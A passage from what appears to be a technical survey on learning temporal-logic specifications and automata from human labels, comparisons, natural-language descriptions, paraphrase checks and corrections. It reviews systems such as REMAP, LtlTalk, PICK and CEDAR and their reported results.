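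The evidence they cite is indirect. Two of the three studies compare choices between items with ratings on a scale, and the third combines preferences with demonstrations. Saying yes or no to a trace is simpler than rating it, so comparisons may have less of an advantage over yes-or-no answers than over ratings.

What a comparison tells the learner depends on how preferences relate to the specification. Shah, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues assume only that the person never prefers an unacceptable trace to an acceptable one. The person may still prefer one acceptable trace to another, perhaps because it is shorter. Under this assumption:

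- "y is better than x" rules out every candidate that accepts x and rejects y.
- "They are equally good" rules out every candidate that gives them different labels.
- "I can't compare them" rules out nothing.

If the person prefers kg to gk, the learner can discard any rule that accepts gk but rejects kg. But it can't conclude that kg is acceptable, since both might be bad. No set of comparisons can eliminate the rule that accepts everything or the rule that rejects everything, so the learner also needs labels.

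The learner may not need many labels. Suppose it had the 11 traces of the key task ranked from worst to best, with no ties. The unacceptable traces would all be at the bottom, and the learner could find the cut-off with four labels by repeated halving. But sorting 11 traces can take 26 comparisons, so the learner could need nearly four comparisons for each of the seven labels it saved.

### Choosing between a label and a comparison

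Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much effort each kind of answer takes. Shah, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues have the user set a cost for a label and a cost for a comparison, and their learner tries to keep the total low. In each round it does the following:

1. It uses a SAT solver to find two automata that fit all the answers so far, preferring small ones.
2. It collects up to four traces, including at least one on which the two automata disagree.
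3. From these traces it picks the best membership query and the best preference query, judged by how many candidates would survive the least helpful answer.
4. It chooses between the two queries at random, with probabilities that favour the one with the lower expected loss.
5. It adds the answer to its constraints and starts again.

The loss in step 4 is the query's cost, divided by the cost of the more expensive query type, times the share of candidates that remain. The learner estimates it with two rules. One assumes the worst answer other than "I can't compare them", and the other averages the losses from earlier rounds. The learner gradually gives more weight to whichever rule has worked better. If a person keeps finding traces incomparable, the second rule's loss estimate for comparisons rises, which moves the learner back towards asking for labels.

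In the main experiment, a robot on coloured tiles already knew that it had to avoid lava and reach a recharging tile. It had to learn that after stepping in water it must visit a drying tile before recharging. A program played the teacher and called about a tenth of the pairs incomparable. Each time the penalty for a membership query doubled, the learner asked fewer of them and replaced each one it dropped with an average of 2.03 preference queries. The average was 2.4 in a second test, which concerned how long a passenger would wait and how close a car could come to others.

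A version of L* needed 11 labels and two equivalence queries for the tile task. The new learner also needed two equivalence queries and asked more questions in total, but it needed fewer than 11 labels once a label was weighted four times as heavily as a comparison.

The number of comparisons needed to replace one label varies widely across the seven Tomita languages, a standard benchmark of small automata. The table gives averages over 20 trials, with a label weighted 8 and a comparison 1. The last two columns are calculated from the others and leave out equivalence queries, which were equally frequent with and without comparisons.

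| Language | Labels, without comparisons | Labels, with comparisons | Comparisons | Total cost without | Total cost with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 28.8 | 27.8 |
| 2 | 7.0 | 3.5 | 8.1 | 56.0 | 36.1 |
| 3 | 7.3 | 2.7 | 15.9 | 58.4 | 37.5 |
| 4 | 16.6 | 6.8 | 84.3 | 132.8 | 138.7 |
| 5 | 11.4 | 4.2 | 9.1 | 91.2 | 42.7 |
| 6 | 6.7 | 5.4 | 4.1 | 53.6 | 47.3 |
| 7 | 18.7 | 12.2 | 78.7 | 149.6 | 176.3 |

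On language 5, comparisons cut the total cost by more than half. On languages 4 and 7 they raised it, so by its own measure the learner would have done better asking only for labels. The loss function may be the cause. With these costs, a comparison that eliminates no candidates has a loss of 1/8, while a label that eliminates half of them has a loss of 1/2. The learner therefore tends to keep asking for low-cost comparisons after they have stopped being useful.

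### REMAP: an observation table without numbers

Shah, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues use comparisons to narrow down a set of candidates. *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries*, by Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri, presents REMAP, a version of L* that asks for comparisons (preference queries) instead of asking membership queries. REMAP learns automata whose states have an output, such as a reward, and can convert the result into a reward machine.

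A comparison doesn't give the learner a number to write in the table, so REMAP fills each entry with a variable and keeps a list of constraints on the variables. If the person finds two traces equally good, REMAP replaces their variables with a single one, a step called unification. Once it has merged all the variables it can, the learner can tell whether two rows match without knowing any of the values, so it can check that the table is closed and consistent just as L* does.

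In the key task, where the possible outputs are 0 and 1, the empty trace, k and g are equally good, so they share one variable, a. The learner has a one-state automaton with the unknown output a. A constraint solver picks a value that fits the constraints, say 0. The teacher rejects the proposal and says that kg should give 1. The learner compares the new traces with the old ones and finds that kg, kgk and kgg are better than the rest, so they share a second variable, b, with b > a. The teacher's reply fixes b at 1, which leaves only 0 for a. The run then continues as in L*, with the same 11 traces.

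Comparisons determine only the order of the traces. A task that rewards success with 1 produces the same answers as a task that rewards it with 100. REMAP gets the actual values from a list of possible outputs given in advance and from the correct output supplied with each counterexample. If there are only two possible outputs, the order is enough once both have appeared. If the possible rewards are 0, 1 and 100, someone has to specify whether success earns 1 or 100.

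REMAP provably ends with the smallest correct automaton, because each counterexample either reveals a new state or settles the value of a variable. For n states and r possible outputs, it makes at most n + r − 1 equivalence queries, or four in the key task. The learner also has to sort the traces in its table, so the number of preference queries grows roughly as N ln N, where N is the number of traces. In the experiments, the number was close to 0.21 N ln N. On that trend, a table of 1,000 traces takes about 1,460 comparisons, while L* would need 1,000 labels.

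Those experiments covered 14 simulated tasks, such as fetching coffee and mail or collecting materials to build a tool. With exact equivalence queries, REMAP learned the right reward machine in every run. When random tests replaced those queries, it learned the right machine more often as the number of tests grew.

The proof of the guarantee assumes that the teacher can check a whole automaton and name the correct reward for a counterexample, which is the kind of absolute judgment that comparisons were meant to avoid. The teacher must also rank traces only by their output. Someone who prefers kg to kkg because kg is shorter, and kkg to k because kkg succeeds, has three levels of preference. Two outputs can't represent three levels, so the constraint solver finds no solution.

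### Other ways of preferring one trace to another

*Learning Quantitative Automata Modulo Theories* (Hsiung, Chaudhuri and Biswas, 2024) extends REMAP to teachers who compare traces by the sum, discounted sum or product of their outputs. Comparisons are then less informative. Suppose the last step of one trace raises its total from 3 to 5, and the last step of another raises its total from 0 to 1. The first trace's last step is worth more. If the totals instead went from 3 to 4 and from 0 to 2, the second trace's last step would be worth more, but the four totals would be in the same order, so comparing them could not distinguish the two cases.

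The extended algorithm, QUINTIC, guesses which outputs are equal and backtracks if a guess fails. It learned all 25 simulated targets. It also works if the teacher says that a value is wrong without giving the right one.

Rahmani and Fu drop the assumption that all traces are comparable. In their example, a robot bee pollinates tulips, daisies and orchids. Its supervisor most wants it to pollinate tulips first and then another kind of flower. The supervisor ranks two other outcomes lower, but neither above the other. In one, the bee pollinates only tulips, and in the other, it pollinates two kinds of flower, starting with daisies or orchids. The automaton for this task gives each state a rank instead of marking it as accepting or not, and some ranks are incomparable.

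Rahmani and Fu's learner works from a fixed set of comparisons. It starts with a tree of all the traces and merges states as long as no comparison contradicts the result. With 100 random traces, each compared with half of the others, it recovered the correct automaton in three of ten attempts. With 200 traces it succeeded in nine of ten, but this required at least 10,000 comparisons, too many to ask of a person. Their stated next step is to have the learner choose which comparisons to request.

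### Asking about sequences of subgoals

A learner can also save questions by asking about larger steps. In *Active Task-Inference-Guided Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Memarian, Xu and colleagues (2020) describe a learner that runs L* on sequences of subgoals, such as "visit the buildings, then the trees". A demonstrator tries to carry out the sequence, and the environment reports whether this completed the task. If it did, the demonstrator repeats the sequence several times, and the learner keeps the recordings as demonstrations. If the sequence is impossible to carry out, the answer is "no".

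The resulting DFA indicates which stage of the task the agent has reached, but not how the agent should move. The learner therefore trains a neural network to assign rewards that explain the demonstrations. The network receives the agent's surroundings and action, along with the current state of the DFA, so the same movement can earn different rewards at different stages.

This second stage also replaces the equivalence query. The learner computes a policy from the rewards and measures how often the policy completes the task. If the success rate is too low, the learner simulates runs until it finds a sequence that the DFA classifies wrongly, and gives that sequence to L* as a counterexample.

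Memarian and colleagues tested the method on three navigation tasks in a simulated landscape. The hardest was to visit regions 0, 1, 2, 3 and then 0 again, with any other order counting as failure. One intermediate DFA accepted the right sequence but also accepted 0, 2, 0, 1, 2, 3, 0, because it didn't treat a visit out of order as permanent failure. L* makes the same mistake in the stricter key task. Another round corrected the DFA, and the learner found the right DFA for all three tasks in at most three rounds.

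On ten new maps, the final policy completed the hardest task 96% of the time. A learner without memory reached 0.3%. A learner with four memory bits, one for each type of region visited, reached 11%, although it reached 93% on the easiest task. Memarian and colleagues attribute the drop to the repeated visit to region 0, which the bits can't record. That can't be the whole explanation, because the bits have a different value before each of the five visits, so a policy could use them to choose the next region. But the bits don't indicate whether the last visit has taken place.

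In this design the environment already contains the rule, and the demonstrator only discovers it. Learning what a person wants would require that person to judge each attempt. Answering "no" to impossible sequences also makes the DFA treat the limits of the training map as part of the rule. If a wall blocks one acceptable order during training, the DFA will reject that order even in a building without the wall.

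### Asking whether two histories call for different behaviour

L* distinguishes the states reached by two prefixes by finding a continuation that separates them. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, instead compare an expert's actions after two histories that end in the same place. If the actions differ, the histories must lead to different states of the reward machine. Their learner isn't given any propositions and must infer which locations matter.

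The learner collects automata that fit the answers so far and looks for a pair of histories that about half of them send to the same state. If the expert behaves differently after the two histories, the automata in that half are wrong. If the expert behaves the same, the learner can't eliminate any automata, because two different states may call for the same action.

In one test, an agent patrolled four rooms in a fixed order on a 4 × 4 grid. The learner began with 1,152 candidates and checked up to 250 pairs for each extra step of history. In 96.6% of 30 trials it reached the correct machine by the time the histories were 13 steps long. With randomly chosen pairs, an average of 378 candidates remained at that point. (Even a perfect learner is left with 36, which differ only in the names of their parts.)

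Shehab and colleagues' learner reads the answers from the expert's policy, which gives the exact probability of each action after any history. A person can't supply these probabilities but might well know whether having the key would change what they did next.

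## Combining natural-language descriptions with example executions

People who want something done usually start by describing it. The description rules out most candidate formulas, but it often leaves several that differ in ways the speaker never thought about. Example executions can settle which formula the speaker meant, because the speaker only has to judge whether each execution is what they wanted.

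Take the sentence "the red light is on in exactly one state, not necessarily the first". Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, in *Eventually, Understanding*, a set of slides from March 2026, use it to show the risk of letting a language model write the formula. They set two formulas beside it, where r means that the red light is on:

r ∧ F G ¬r

¬r U (r ∧ X G ¬r)

Someone who doesn't know LTL can't choose between the two formulas. Over infinite traces, r ∧ F G ¬r requires the light to be on at the start and later go off for good. The formula with "until" requires the light to stay off, come on for one state and then stay off forever, which is what the sentence means. The run "off, on, then off forever" satisfies only the "until" formula, and "on, on, then off forever" satisfies only the other. Anyone who understands the sentence can label both runs.

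### One sentence and one demonstration

Gavran, Darulova and Majumdar (2020), in *Interactive Synthesis of Temporal Specifications from Examples and Natural Language*, built a system called LtlTalk on this pattern. It controls a simulated robot that moves over dry and wet tiles and picks up coloured shapes. If LtlTalk can't parse a command, such as "take one red item from (7,4)", the user steers the robot through one example. The system then works as follows:

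1. It derives negative examples from the demonstration. It assumes that the user stopped as soon as the task was done, so every shorter version of the run counts as a failure. It also assumes that the user picked up no more than necessary, so the same run with fewer items counts as a failure too.
2. It generates a handful of candidate formulas, five in the main experiment, that accept the demonstration, reject the failures and resemble the description.
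3. It takes the two highest-ranked candidates and constructs a small world and a short run on which they disagree.
4. The user accepts or rejects the run. LtlTalk deletes the candidates that disagree with the answer and repeats step 3 until one is left.

For the red item, the candidates include picking one red item, picking one item of any colour, picking every red item, and crossing water before picking every red item. LtlTalk first shows the robot picking a green triangle, which the user rejects. It then shows the robot picking one of two red items without crossing water. The user accepts this, which leaves only "one red item" as a candidate.

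The assumption in step 1 rules out many candidate rules but doesn't settle questions of order. For the plate-then-bowl demonstration, it means that an empty table and a table with only a plate are both failures. That eliminates the 8 rules that don't require the bowl, out of the 20 that fit the demonstration, but leaves both φ1 and φ2.

Step 2 uses optimisation modulo theories. The solver receives hard constraints, which every solution must meet, and soft constraints, each with a penalty weight for breaking it. The hard constraints require a well-formed formula, up to a maximum size, that classifies all the examples correctly. Each soft constraint is met if a particular operator or proposition appears in the formula, and its weight depends on how closely the name of that operator or proposition matches the words of the description or their synonyms. The word "red" in the description therefore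 favours formulas that mention red items. A further objective favours small formulas, because the solver could otherwise score well just by adding more operators and propositions.

Gavran and colleagues ran ten tasks five times each. These are the results with and without each ingredient:

| What the system used | Runs that ended with the target, of 50 |
|---|---|
| Description, demonstration and questions | 38 |
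| Description and demonstration, taking the top candidate without asking | 15 |
| Demonstration and questions, no description | 9 |
| All three, but without treating shortened runs as failures | 16 |

Neither descriptions nor questions worked well alone. With both, the user answered an average of 2.4 questions and waited 9.6 seconds in total. The target was among the five initial candidates in 38 runs, and the same number of runs succeeded. The questions could only identify a target that was among those candidates, and they seem to have done so every time.

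Two tasks failed every time because their formulas were larger than the size limit. One of them, "get one item from (1,2) and one from (3,1)", still failed when Gavran and colleagues raised the limit. The demonstration had visited (1,2) first, and the system returned a rule that required that order because the ordered formula is smaller than the unordered one. A second demonstration fixed this. Shah and colleagues found false order constraints in beliefs learned from repeated demonstrations, and this failure shows that such constraints can also appear when the person has described the task in words.

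The solver did better than enumeration here, whereas Roy and Huang found enumeration faster. Given 20 seconds, an enumerator guided by the description reached the target on only five of the ten tasks. This is probably because these tasks have more propositions. Picking up a single red circle makes six of them true, such as "one red" and "every circle", while Roy and Huang's free-trace targets used only three in all.

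### Reusing an answer for other commands

After a user teaches the command "take one red item from (7,4)", LtlTalk looks for parts that occur in both the sentence and the learned formula and replaces them with categories. "One red item" becomes any quantity and description, and "(7,4)" becomes any location. With the resulting grammar rule, the robot can understand "take every triangle item from (4,0)" without a demonstration or a question.

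Users can also combine learned commands. Sorting items by colour into four corners needs a formula far too large for the solver, but the task is only four deliveries joined by "and". Once users have taught one delivery, they can state the whole task in a sentence and name that sentence.

The generalisation sometimes produces rules that are too broad, such as one that accepts "bring three yellow red from kitchen to bathroom". LtlTalk handles bad rules by showing the user a ranked list of possible executions for each command and lowering the score of rules whose executions the user doesn't choose. It can only learn co-safe formulas, whose satisfaction can be confirmed after finitely many steps. It can therefore learn "no fork until the bowl is down", but it can't learn a permanent ban such as G ¬Fork.

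### Questions about order and time

Signal temporal logic (STL) extends LTL to requirements on quantities that vary over continuous time, such as position or speed. Its basic statements compare a quantity with a constant, and its operators carry time intervals. For example, G with the interval [0,10] applied to "speed < 2" means the speed stays below 2 for the next ten seconds, and F with the interval [0,15] applied to "lamp on" means the lamp is on at some point in the next fifteen seconds.

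*Interactive Learning from Natural Language and Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic* (Mohammadinejad, Thomason and Deshmukh, 2022) describes DialogueSTL, a system that asks about such details in words. Given "turn on the lamp and pick up the cube", it splits the sentence at the verbs, matches each phrase to a basic statement and matches "and" to an operator. It always adds "eventually" as a possible operator because people often leave it unsaid. These parts yield nine formulas with the numbers left blank.

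DialogueSTL then asks whether the two tasks must happen in sequence. If the user says yes, it discards six of the nine formulas. It asks for any missing number, such as the time limit, and chooses the formula that accepts the user's demonstration and rejects its shortened versions. It can also ask the user to rephrase a part of the sentence it doesn't recognise.

When the missing detail is a number, asking for it directly takes far fewer answers than asking the user to label examples. Finding a deadline between 1 and 1,000 seconds takes about ten yes-or-no labels, even if each one halves the range, but the user can state the deadline in one answer.

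Mohammadinejad and colleagues tested DialogueSTL on ten sentences and 107 machine-written paraphrases of them, with a program answering its questions. DialogueSTL needed about one question for single tasks and bans and three for sequences. It found exactly the intended formula in 71% to 100% of attempts, depending on the sentence, and sequences were the hardest.

However, at least one of the intended formulas doesn't match its sentence. For "turn on the lamp before picking up the purple cube", the formula is F(lamp on U cube picked up), with time limits on both operators. Under the usual definition, "until" is satisfied at once if its second part already holds, so a robot that picks up the cube within ten seconds with the lamp off satisfies the formula. A program that answers from the formula would accept this run, but a person who saw it would reject it.

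### PICK: choosing a formula without reading one

In *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, Prasad, Austen and colleagues let people choose a formula entirely by judging runs. Their tool, PICK, collects candidate formulas for a description, about four by default. It can get them by prompting one or more language models or by mutating a formula it already has. A mutation can be a random syntax change or can introduce a known misconception, such as the belief that x must become false when y becomes true in "x until y".

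PICK merges equivalent candidates and shows runs two at a time. To compare candidates A and B, it shows one run that only A accepts and one that only B accepts. If B accepts every run that A does, PICK instead pairs a run that both accept with one that only B accepts. Prasad and colleagues chose pairs because research on learning suggests that people notice differences more easily when they see two contrasting cases side by side.

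The user accepts a run, rejects it or marks it as unsure. If the user accepts the run, every candidate formula that also accepts it gets an upvote and every other candidate gets a downvote. If the user rejects the run, the candidates that accept it get a downvote and the rest get nothing, so a candidate can't win merely because the user disliked everything else. Two downvotes eliminate a candidate, and the winner needs at least one upvote. In pilot studies of regular expressions, many people eliminated every candidate when one downvote was enough.

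If no candidate survives, PICK reports this, and the user can reword the description. PICK then immediately applies the earlier verdicts to the new candidates.

For the LTL study, Prasad and colleagues took the candidates from formulas that people trained in LTL had written in earlier research, so no language model was involved. These are the nine for the red light, with three runs that would be enough to find the right one if every answer were correct and one contradiction were enough to eliminate a formula:

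| Formula | When the red light is on | Off, on, off forever | Always off | Off, on, on, off forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ¬r U (r ∧ X G ¬r) | Exactly once | yes | no | no |
| G(r → X G ¬r) | At most once | yes | yes | no |
| F(r ∧ X G ¬r) | At least once, then off for good | yes | no | yes |
| F r ∧ (r → X G ¬r) | At least once, and only once if it starts on | yes | no | yes |
| F r | At least once | yes | no | yes |
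| F X r | At least once after the first state | yes | no | yes |
| X(F r U G ¬r) | Any number of times, then off for good | yes | yes | yes |
| G(F r → X G ¬r) ∧ F r | In the first state only | no | no | no |
| F r → G ¬r | Never | no | yes | no |

In the study, a candidate needed four upvotes to win and still took two downvotes to eliminate, so even a flawless participant would have needed eight classifications. The slides give a median of 13 classifications for the problem with nine candidates, 10 for the one with seven and 8 for the one with three. Among participants who reached the right formula, the medians were 14, 16 and 8. The large gap on the seven-candidate problem means that participants who got it wrong usually finished sooner, perhaps because they had eliminated the right formula early.

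The 50 participants were crowd workers with programming experience, whom Prasad and colleagues did not expect to know LTL. They saw runs, not formulas, and got 84 of 150 answers right, or 56%. In the two earlier studies, people trained in LTL scored 43% and 44% on the same problems, but they had to write formulas from scratch, whereas the novices chose from a list that always contained the right one. The novices' advantage was statistically clear only on the red-light problem above. The result shows that people can select a temporal formula without understanding the notation, but not that they would do better than experts at the same task.

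Two further studies made a fairer comparison, using access-control policies and regular expressions, which describe exactly the languages that finite automata recognise. A control group picked from a list of candidates without seeing examples. Across seven problems, 22% to 62% of that group answered correctly, compared with 58% to 84% of participants who classified examples. Letting those participants see the candidates as well made no significant difference.

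On one regular-expression problem, about dates, all the candidates were wrong, so the correct outcome was to eliminate them all. About two-thirds of the classifiers did so, while 26% of the control group recognised that none fitted. Part of this success may come from a general tendency to eliminate every candidate. On the access-control problems, which always included a correct candidate, classifiers were two to four times as likely as the control group to reject everything. Prasad and colleagues argue that this is the safer mistake, since a person with no answer at least knows that something is wrong.

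### When the list of candidates is long

LtlTalk compares the top two candidates, which guarantees only that each answer removes at least one, so n candidates can take n − 1 questions. This matters little with five candidates, but a language model may produce dozens of readings of a long requirement. Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Requirements Formalization*, therefore look for runs that about half of the candidates accept, which reduces the number of questions to roughly log₂ n.

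Their system, ARTEMIS, also simplifies each run. The language model breaks the requirement into phrases and translates them into a restricted form of English with a fixed meaning in temporal logic. "Exceeding sensor limits" can become "upon limit", which refers to the first time the limit is exceeded, or "whenever limit", which refers to every time. The user chooses between them by looking at a run with only a few variables instead of one that covers the whole requirement. For requirements with more than ten candidates, Mendoza and colleagues report that ARTEMIS reduced checking effort by an average factor of 2.5 compared with earlier tools.

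### Why a wrong hint can be harmless or fatal

LtlTalk, DialogueSTL and PICK all start from a description. Roy and Huang instead let the teacher add hints to a learner that already works from labels alone. The teacher names a type of complaint and then, if possible, a specific requirement. Each type points to a family of formulas, such as F a and G(b → F a) for "something is missing".

The learner can use a hint to rank candidate formulas or to prune them. If it ranks them, it considers the formulas nearest to the hinted family first but still considers all the others. If it prunes them, it starts with only the formulas that fit the hint and widens the search only if none of them agrees with all the labels.

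| Hint | Labels, free traces | Target found, of 100 | Labels, environments | Target found, of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.2 | 100 | 12.5 | 80 |
| Correct type of complaint, ranking | 16.0 | 100 | 12.4 | 80 |
| Correct type of complaint, pruning | 14.6 | 100 | 10.5 | 80 |
| Wrong type of complaint, ranking | 15.7 | 100 | 12.6 | 80 |
| Wrong type of complaint, pruning | 13.7 | 74 | 8.8 | 43 |
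| Wrong specific requirement, pruning | 15.1 | 58 | – | – |

With the exhaustive learner, correct pruning hints saved 10% of the labels on free traces and 16% in environments, and correct specific requirements, which were available for only some targets, saved about two labels per run. To give a hint, the teacher has to answer at least one extra question, which is harder than giving a yes-or-no label, so the net saving in effort is small.

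Ranking is safe because it changes only the order of the comparisons. The labels still determine which formulas remain, and the exhaustive learner still compares them all, so a misleading order can at worst make the questions less useful.

Pruning is dangerous when the hint is wrong. Suppose the target is φ2, which allows either order, but the teacher mistakenly adds that the plate goes down before the bowl. The learner now considers only formulas that imply ¬Bowl U Plate. These formulas all reject bowl-first runs, so the learner never asks about one, even though the answer would expose the mistake. On the runs it does ask about, φ2 gives the same labels as φ1, and the learner confidently returns φ1. Only an accepted bowl-first run in the starting sample could have prevented this, because it would contradict every formula that fits the hint.

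A learner that prunes with a wrong requirement tends to end with the target and the hint joined by "and", if that combination is within its size limit. In Roy and Huang's example, which fits this pattern, the target was G F a and the wrong hint was F a. The learner returned F G a, which differs from the target only on the empty trace. This error would hardly matter, but it shows that even a slightly wrong hint can change the result, since Roy and Huang had deliberately chosen false requirements that excluded as few acceptable traces as possible.

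A learner that keeps only the top of a ranked list is pruning the rest. LtlTalk's soft constraints never forbid a formula, but a target that matches the description poorly can fall out of the top five, and no later answer will bring it back. This also explains why natural language made a much bigger difference in LtlTalk than in Roy and Huang's learner. In LtlTalk, the description determined whether the target was on the list at all, whereas Roy and Huang's learner had every formula up to the size limit as a candidate, so a correct hint could only reduce the number of questions.

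### Checking a paraphrase

A person can also check a translation in words. An early tool, *nl2spec* (2023), shows how it translated each part of a sentence and lets the user edit or delete these partial translations or choose alternatives from a menu. This requires some ability to read formulas. In *Feedback Makes Perfect* (Ye and Yin, 2026), the user doesn't see the formulas. A language model translates a requirement into STL, and another component turns the formula back into English without access to the original sentence, so it can't use that sentence to correct translation errors in the paraphrase. The user accepts the paraphrase or explains what is wrong with it, in which case the model tries again, for up to ten rounds in total.

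In one example, a projector blind must remain closed for the next five minutes. The first paraphrase is that the blind is closed at some point within the next 300 seconds. The user objects that one instant isn't enough, the model replaces F with G, and the user accepts the second version.

The same three-billion-parameter model failed on a longer requirement. A robot had to stay still in a room for the first 15 minutes after 7:00, pick up food between 7:15 and 7:20, deliver it within two minutes, and keep its speed below 2 metres per second throughout. The model's first formula required only that the robot be still at some moment in the next 15 seconds. By the fourth round, the model had corrected that part to the full 15 minutes, but the formula still omitted the pickup, delivery and speed limit. It repeated this formula in every round up to the tenth, although the paraphrase showed the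 omissions and the user restated the missing parts each time.

How much the loop helps therefore depends heavily on the model:

| Model | Correct at first attempt | Accepted after the loop | Corrections per requirement | Accepted by real users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 6.8% | 7.8% | 8.34 | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 17.6% | 48.0% | 5.34 | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 45.2% | 76.0% | 2.83 | 62.5% |
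| Qwen3.8, 27 billion | 86.4% | 98.0% | 0.41 | 100% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 89.0% | 99.2% | 0.20 | 92.5% |

The middle three columns come from 500 requirements, with language models playing the user. Ye and Yin report that even the best models reached only about 89% on the first attempt, and attribute this ceiling to information missing from the text. The ceiling is partly a result of their test set, because 43 of the 500 requirements omit something needed for the formula, such as a time limit. A perfect translator that never guessed would therefore score 91.4%.

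Both the content of the corrections and the extra attempts mattered. When Ye and Yin replaced each correction with a bare instruction to try again, accuracy fell by about 26 percentage points for the 3- and 7-billion-parameter models and by about 10 for two larger models.

The last column covers 280 sessions in which people, rather than simulated users, checked the paraphrases, with 40 requirements for each of seven models. They accepted a formula in 202 sessions, or 72%. Ye and Yin do not report how many of those formulas were correct. Of the 634 formulas that simulated users accepted, experts confirmed 629 as correct.

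That accuracy depends on a careful judge, because a single mistaken acceptance ends the session. When Ye and Yin made the judge accept 10% of wrong formulas, the 7-billion-parameter model appeared to succeed on 92% of requirements, but its true accuracy fell from 76% to 62.5%. Weak models are affected most because they present more wrong formulas. If a model is wrong in all ten rounds, a judge with that error rate will accept one of its formulas about 65% of the time.

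### Paraphrases compared with traces

When a person accepts a paraphrase, they approve a whole rule at once, which is close to answering an equivalence query. A single correction to the paraphrase can supply a deadline or condition that was missing from every candidate formula, whereas a label on a trace can only help the learner choose among the formulas it already has.

But readers can misunderstand even an accurate paraphrase. F(r ∧ X G ¬r), one of the nine formulas for the red light, means "At some point the red light is on, and from the next state onward it stays off." Many readers would take that to mean "exactly once", although the formula also accepts a light that comes on many times before going off for good. The run "off, on, on, off forever" shows the difference without requiring anyone to interpret a sentence, because it satisfies the formula but the light is on twice. Mendoza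 and colleagues note more generally that judging one trace is often easier than deciding whether a specification captures every allowed behaviour.

These studies do not compare the two methods directly. PICK's control groups read formal expressions, not paraphrases, and Ye and Yin did not have anyone label traces.

A language model can fail to apply a correction, as the food-delivery case shows, whereas a program can check every later formula against a labeled run. If the user had rejected one run in which the robot stood still for 15 minutes and then did nothing, the system could have automatically discarded the repeated formula in rounds 5 to 10. The model would still have had to produce a better formula, but the user would not have had to read the same wrong paraphrase six more times.

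## Learning from corrections, counterexamples and feedback during the task

A person watching a robot can give it feedback before a run ends by taking the fork out of its gripper, pressing a "go back" button or telling it that its last move was bad. This takes little effort, because they act only when something seems wrong. But they aren't answering a question, so the learner has to work out what they were reacting to.

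A correction shows the learner what the robot had planned to do next, what the person replaced it with, and when they stepped in. The two runs are identical up to that moment. But the person can't see the robot's plan and has to guess it. Someone who grabs the fork may not realise that the robot was about to put it back in the drawer. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* points out that the alternatives are implicit too. The person never sees a list of options, and the learner has to turn a push on the arm into a whole trajectory before it can compare anything.

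### One correction, several explanations

Suppose the robot has laid the bowl and then the plate, and is reaching for the fork. The teacher takes the fork away and ends the run. The planned sequence of states was ∅, {Bowl}, {Bowl, Plate}, {Bowl, Plate, Fork}, and the corrected run stops after {Bowl, Plate}.

The obvious explanation is that the teacher doesn't want a fork. But perhaps they wanted the plate down before the bowl. The run was then already spoiled two steps earlier, and they were slow to react. These are some of the rules the teacher might have in mind:

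| Rule | Planned run | Corrected run | Survives the weak reading? | Survives the strong reading? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ2: a bowl, never a fork | rejected | accepted | yes | yes |
| φ1: the same, with the plate before the bowl | rejected | rejected | yes | no |
| Plate before bowl, fork allowed | rejected | rejected | yes | no |
| A bowl, and nothing else matters | accepted | accepted | yes | no |
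| A bowl and a fork | accepted | rejected | no | no |

On the weak reading, the correction means only that the replacement is better than the plan. Like the comparisons described earlier, it then eliminates only the rules that accept the plan and reject the replacement. On the strong reading, the correction means that the replacement is acceptable and the plan is not, so the learner keeps only the rules that accept the replacement and reject the plan.

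The weak reading keeps all 20 rules that fit the earlier plate-then-bowl demonstration, while the strong reading keeps only four, all of which forbid the fork and let the plate and bowl go down in either order. If the target is φ1, the run could no longer satisfy it by then, however it ended, so the strong reading eliminates the correct rule even though the teacher knows that rule and had a good reason to step in.

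A compromise is to treat the correction as a "no" to the planned run and conclude nothing about the replacement. That leaves 11 of the 20 rules, including both φ1 and φ2. This compromise still assumes that the teacher stepped in because of a violation, not because they needed the fork for something else.

Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, take the weak reading and argue that a correction may just be an acceptable recovery from a bad position. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025) goes further than the strong reading. It assumes that the expert always knows the best corrective action and carries it out accurately, and lists this among its limitations.

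### Finding the step that went wrong

The learner can follow up a correction with a question. After the fork incident, it could ask whether plate, bowl and then fork would have been acceptable. Of the 11 remaining rules, five accept that run and six reject it, so either answer removes about half of them. It could also ask whether it was already too late to complete the run acceptably when the teacher stepped in. The answer would be "yes" under seven of the rules and "no" under the other four.

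Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, ask something close to the last question. People in their study supervised a simulated car and took over when it drove badly. Sometimes they didn't react in time, and sometimes they waited to see whether the car would recover. After each takeover they graded the situation from 1 (a minor mistake) to 4 (a crash that had happened or that they could no longer prevent).

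The learner uses the grades to compare stretches of driving. A stretch that led to a takeover counts as worse than one that didn't if the supervisor was at least as tolerant during the first as during the second. The learner uses these comparisons to learn a cost for each state and action. On a simulated highway, the resulting policy crashed or left the road in 34% of runs, compared with 85% for a standard method that imitates the takeovers. When Zhu and colleagues replaced people's own grades with the rough level of tolerance those people had been told to aim for, the policy's rate rose from 34% to 58%.

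They also tried treating every state in the 30 steps before a takeover as bad. This worked poorly, presumably because many of those states were fine. A learner of automata would make the same mistake if it concluded from the fork incident that laying the plate was wrong. But their cost function wouldn't solve the problem for rules about order, because it scores each state and action without regard to history.

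### Counterexamples from a person in CEDAR

In *CEDAR* (2026), Chen, Velasquez and Trivedi have people correct an automaton with whole traces. Their agent plays Minecraft and follows instructions such as "collect diamonds but sleep at night". It learns one DFA for the skill and another for the constraint, then runs them together and allows only what both accept.

A language model answers the membership queries. For skills, the game supplies the counterexamples, since the agent can follow its DFA and see whether it ends up with a diamond. The game can't show what the user meant by "sleep at night", so for constraints a person may supply counterexamples by annotating a recorded trajectory, providing the log of a demonstration, or writing a trace directly in the DFA's symbols.

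Interventions reveal rules that are too loose but rarely ones that are too strict. If the robot follows φ1 when the target is φ2, it always lays the plate first, and nobody has a reason to stop it. A demonstration with the bowl first immediately shows that the constraint is unnecessary.

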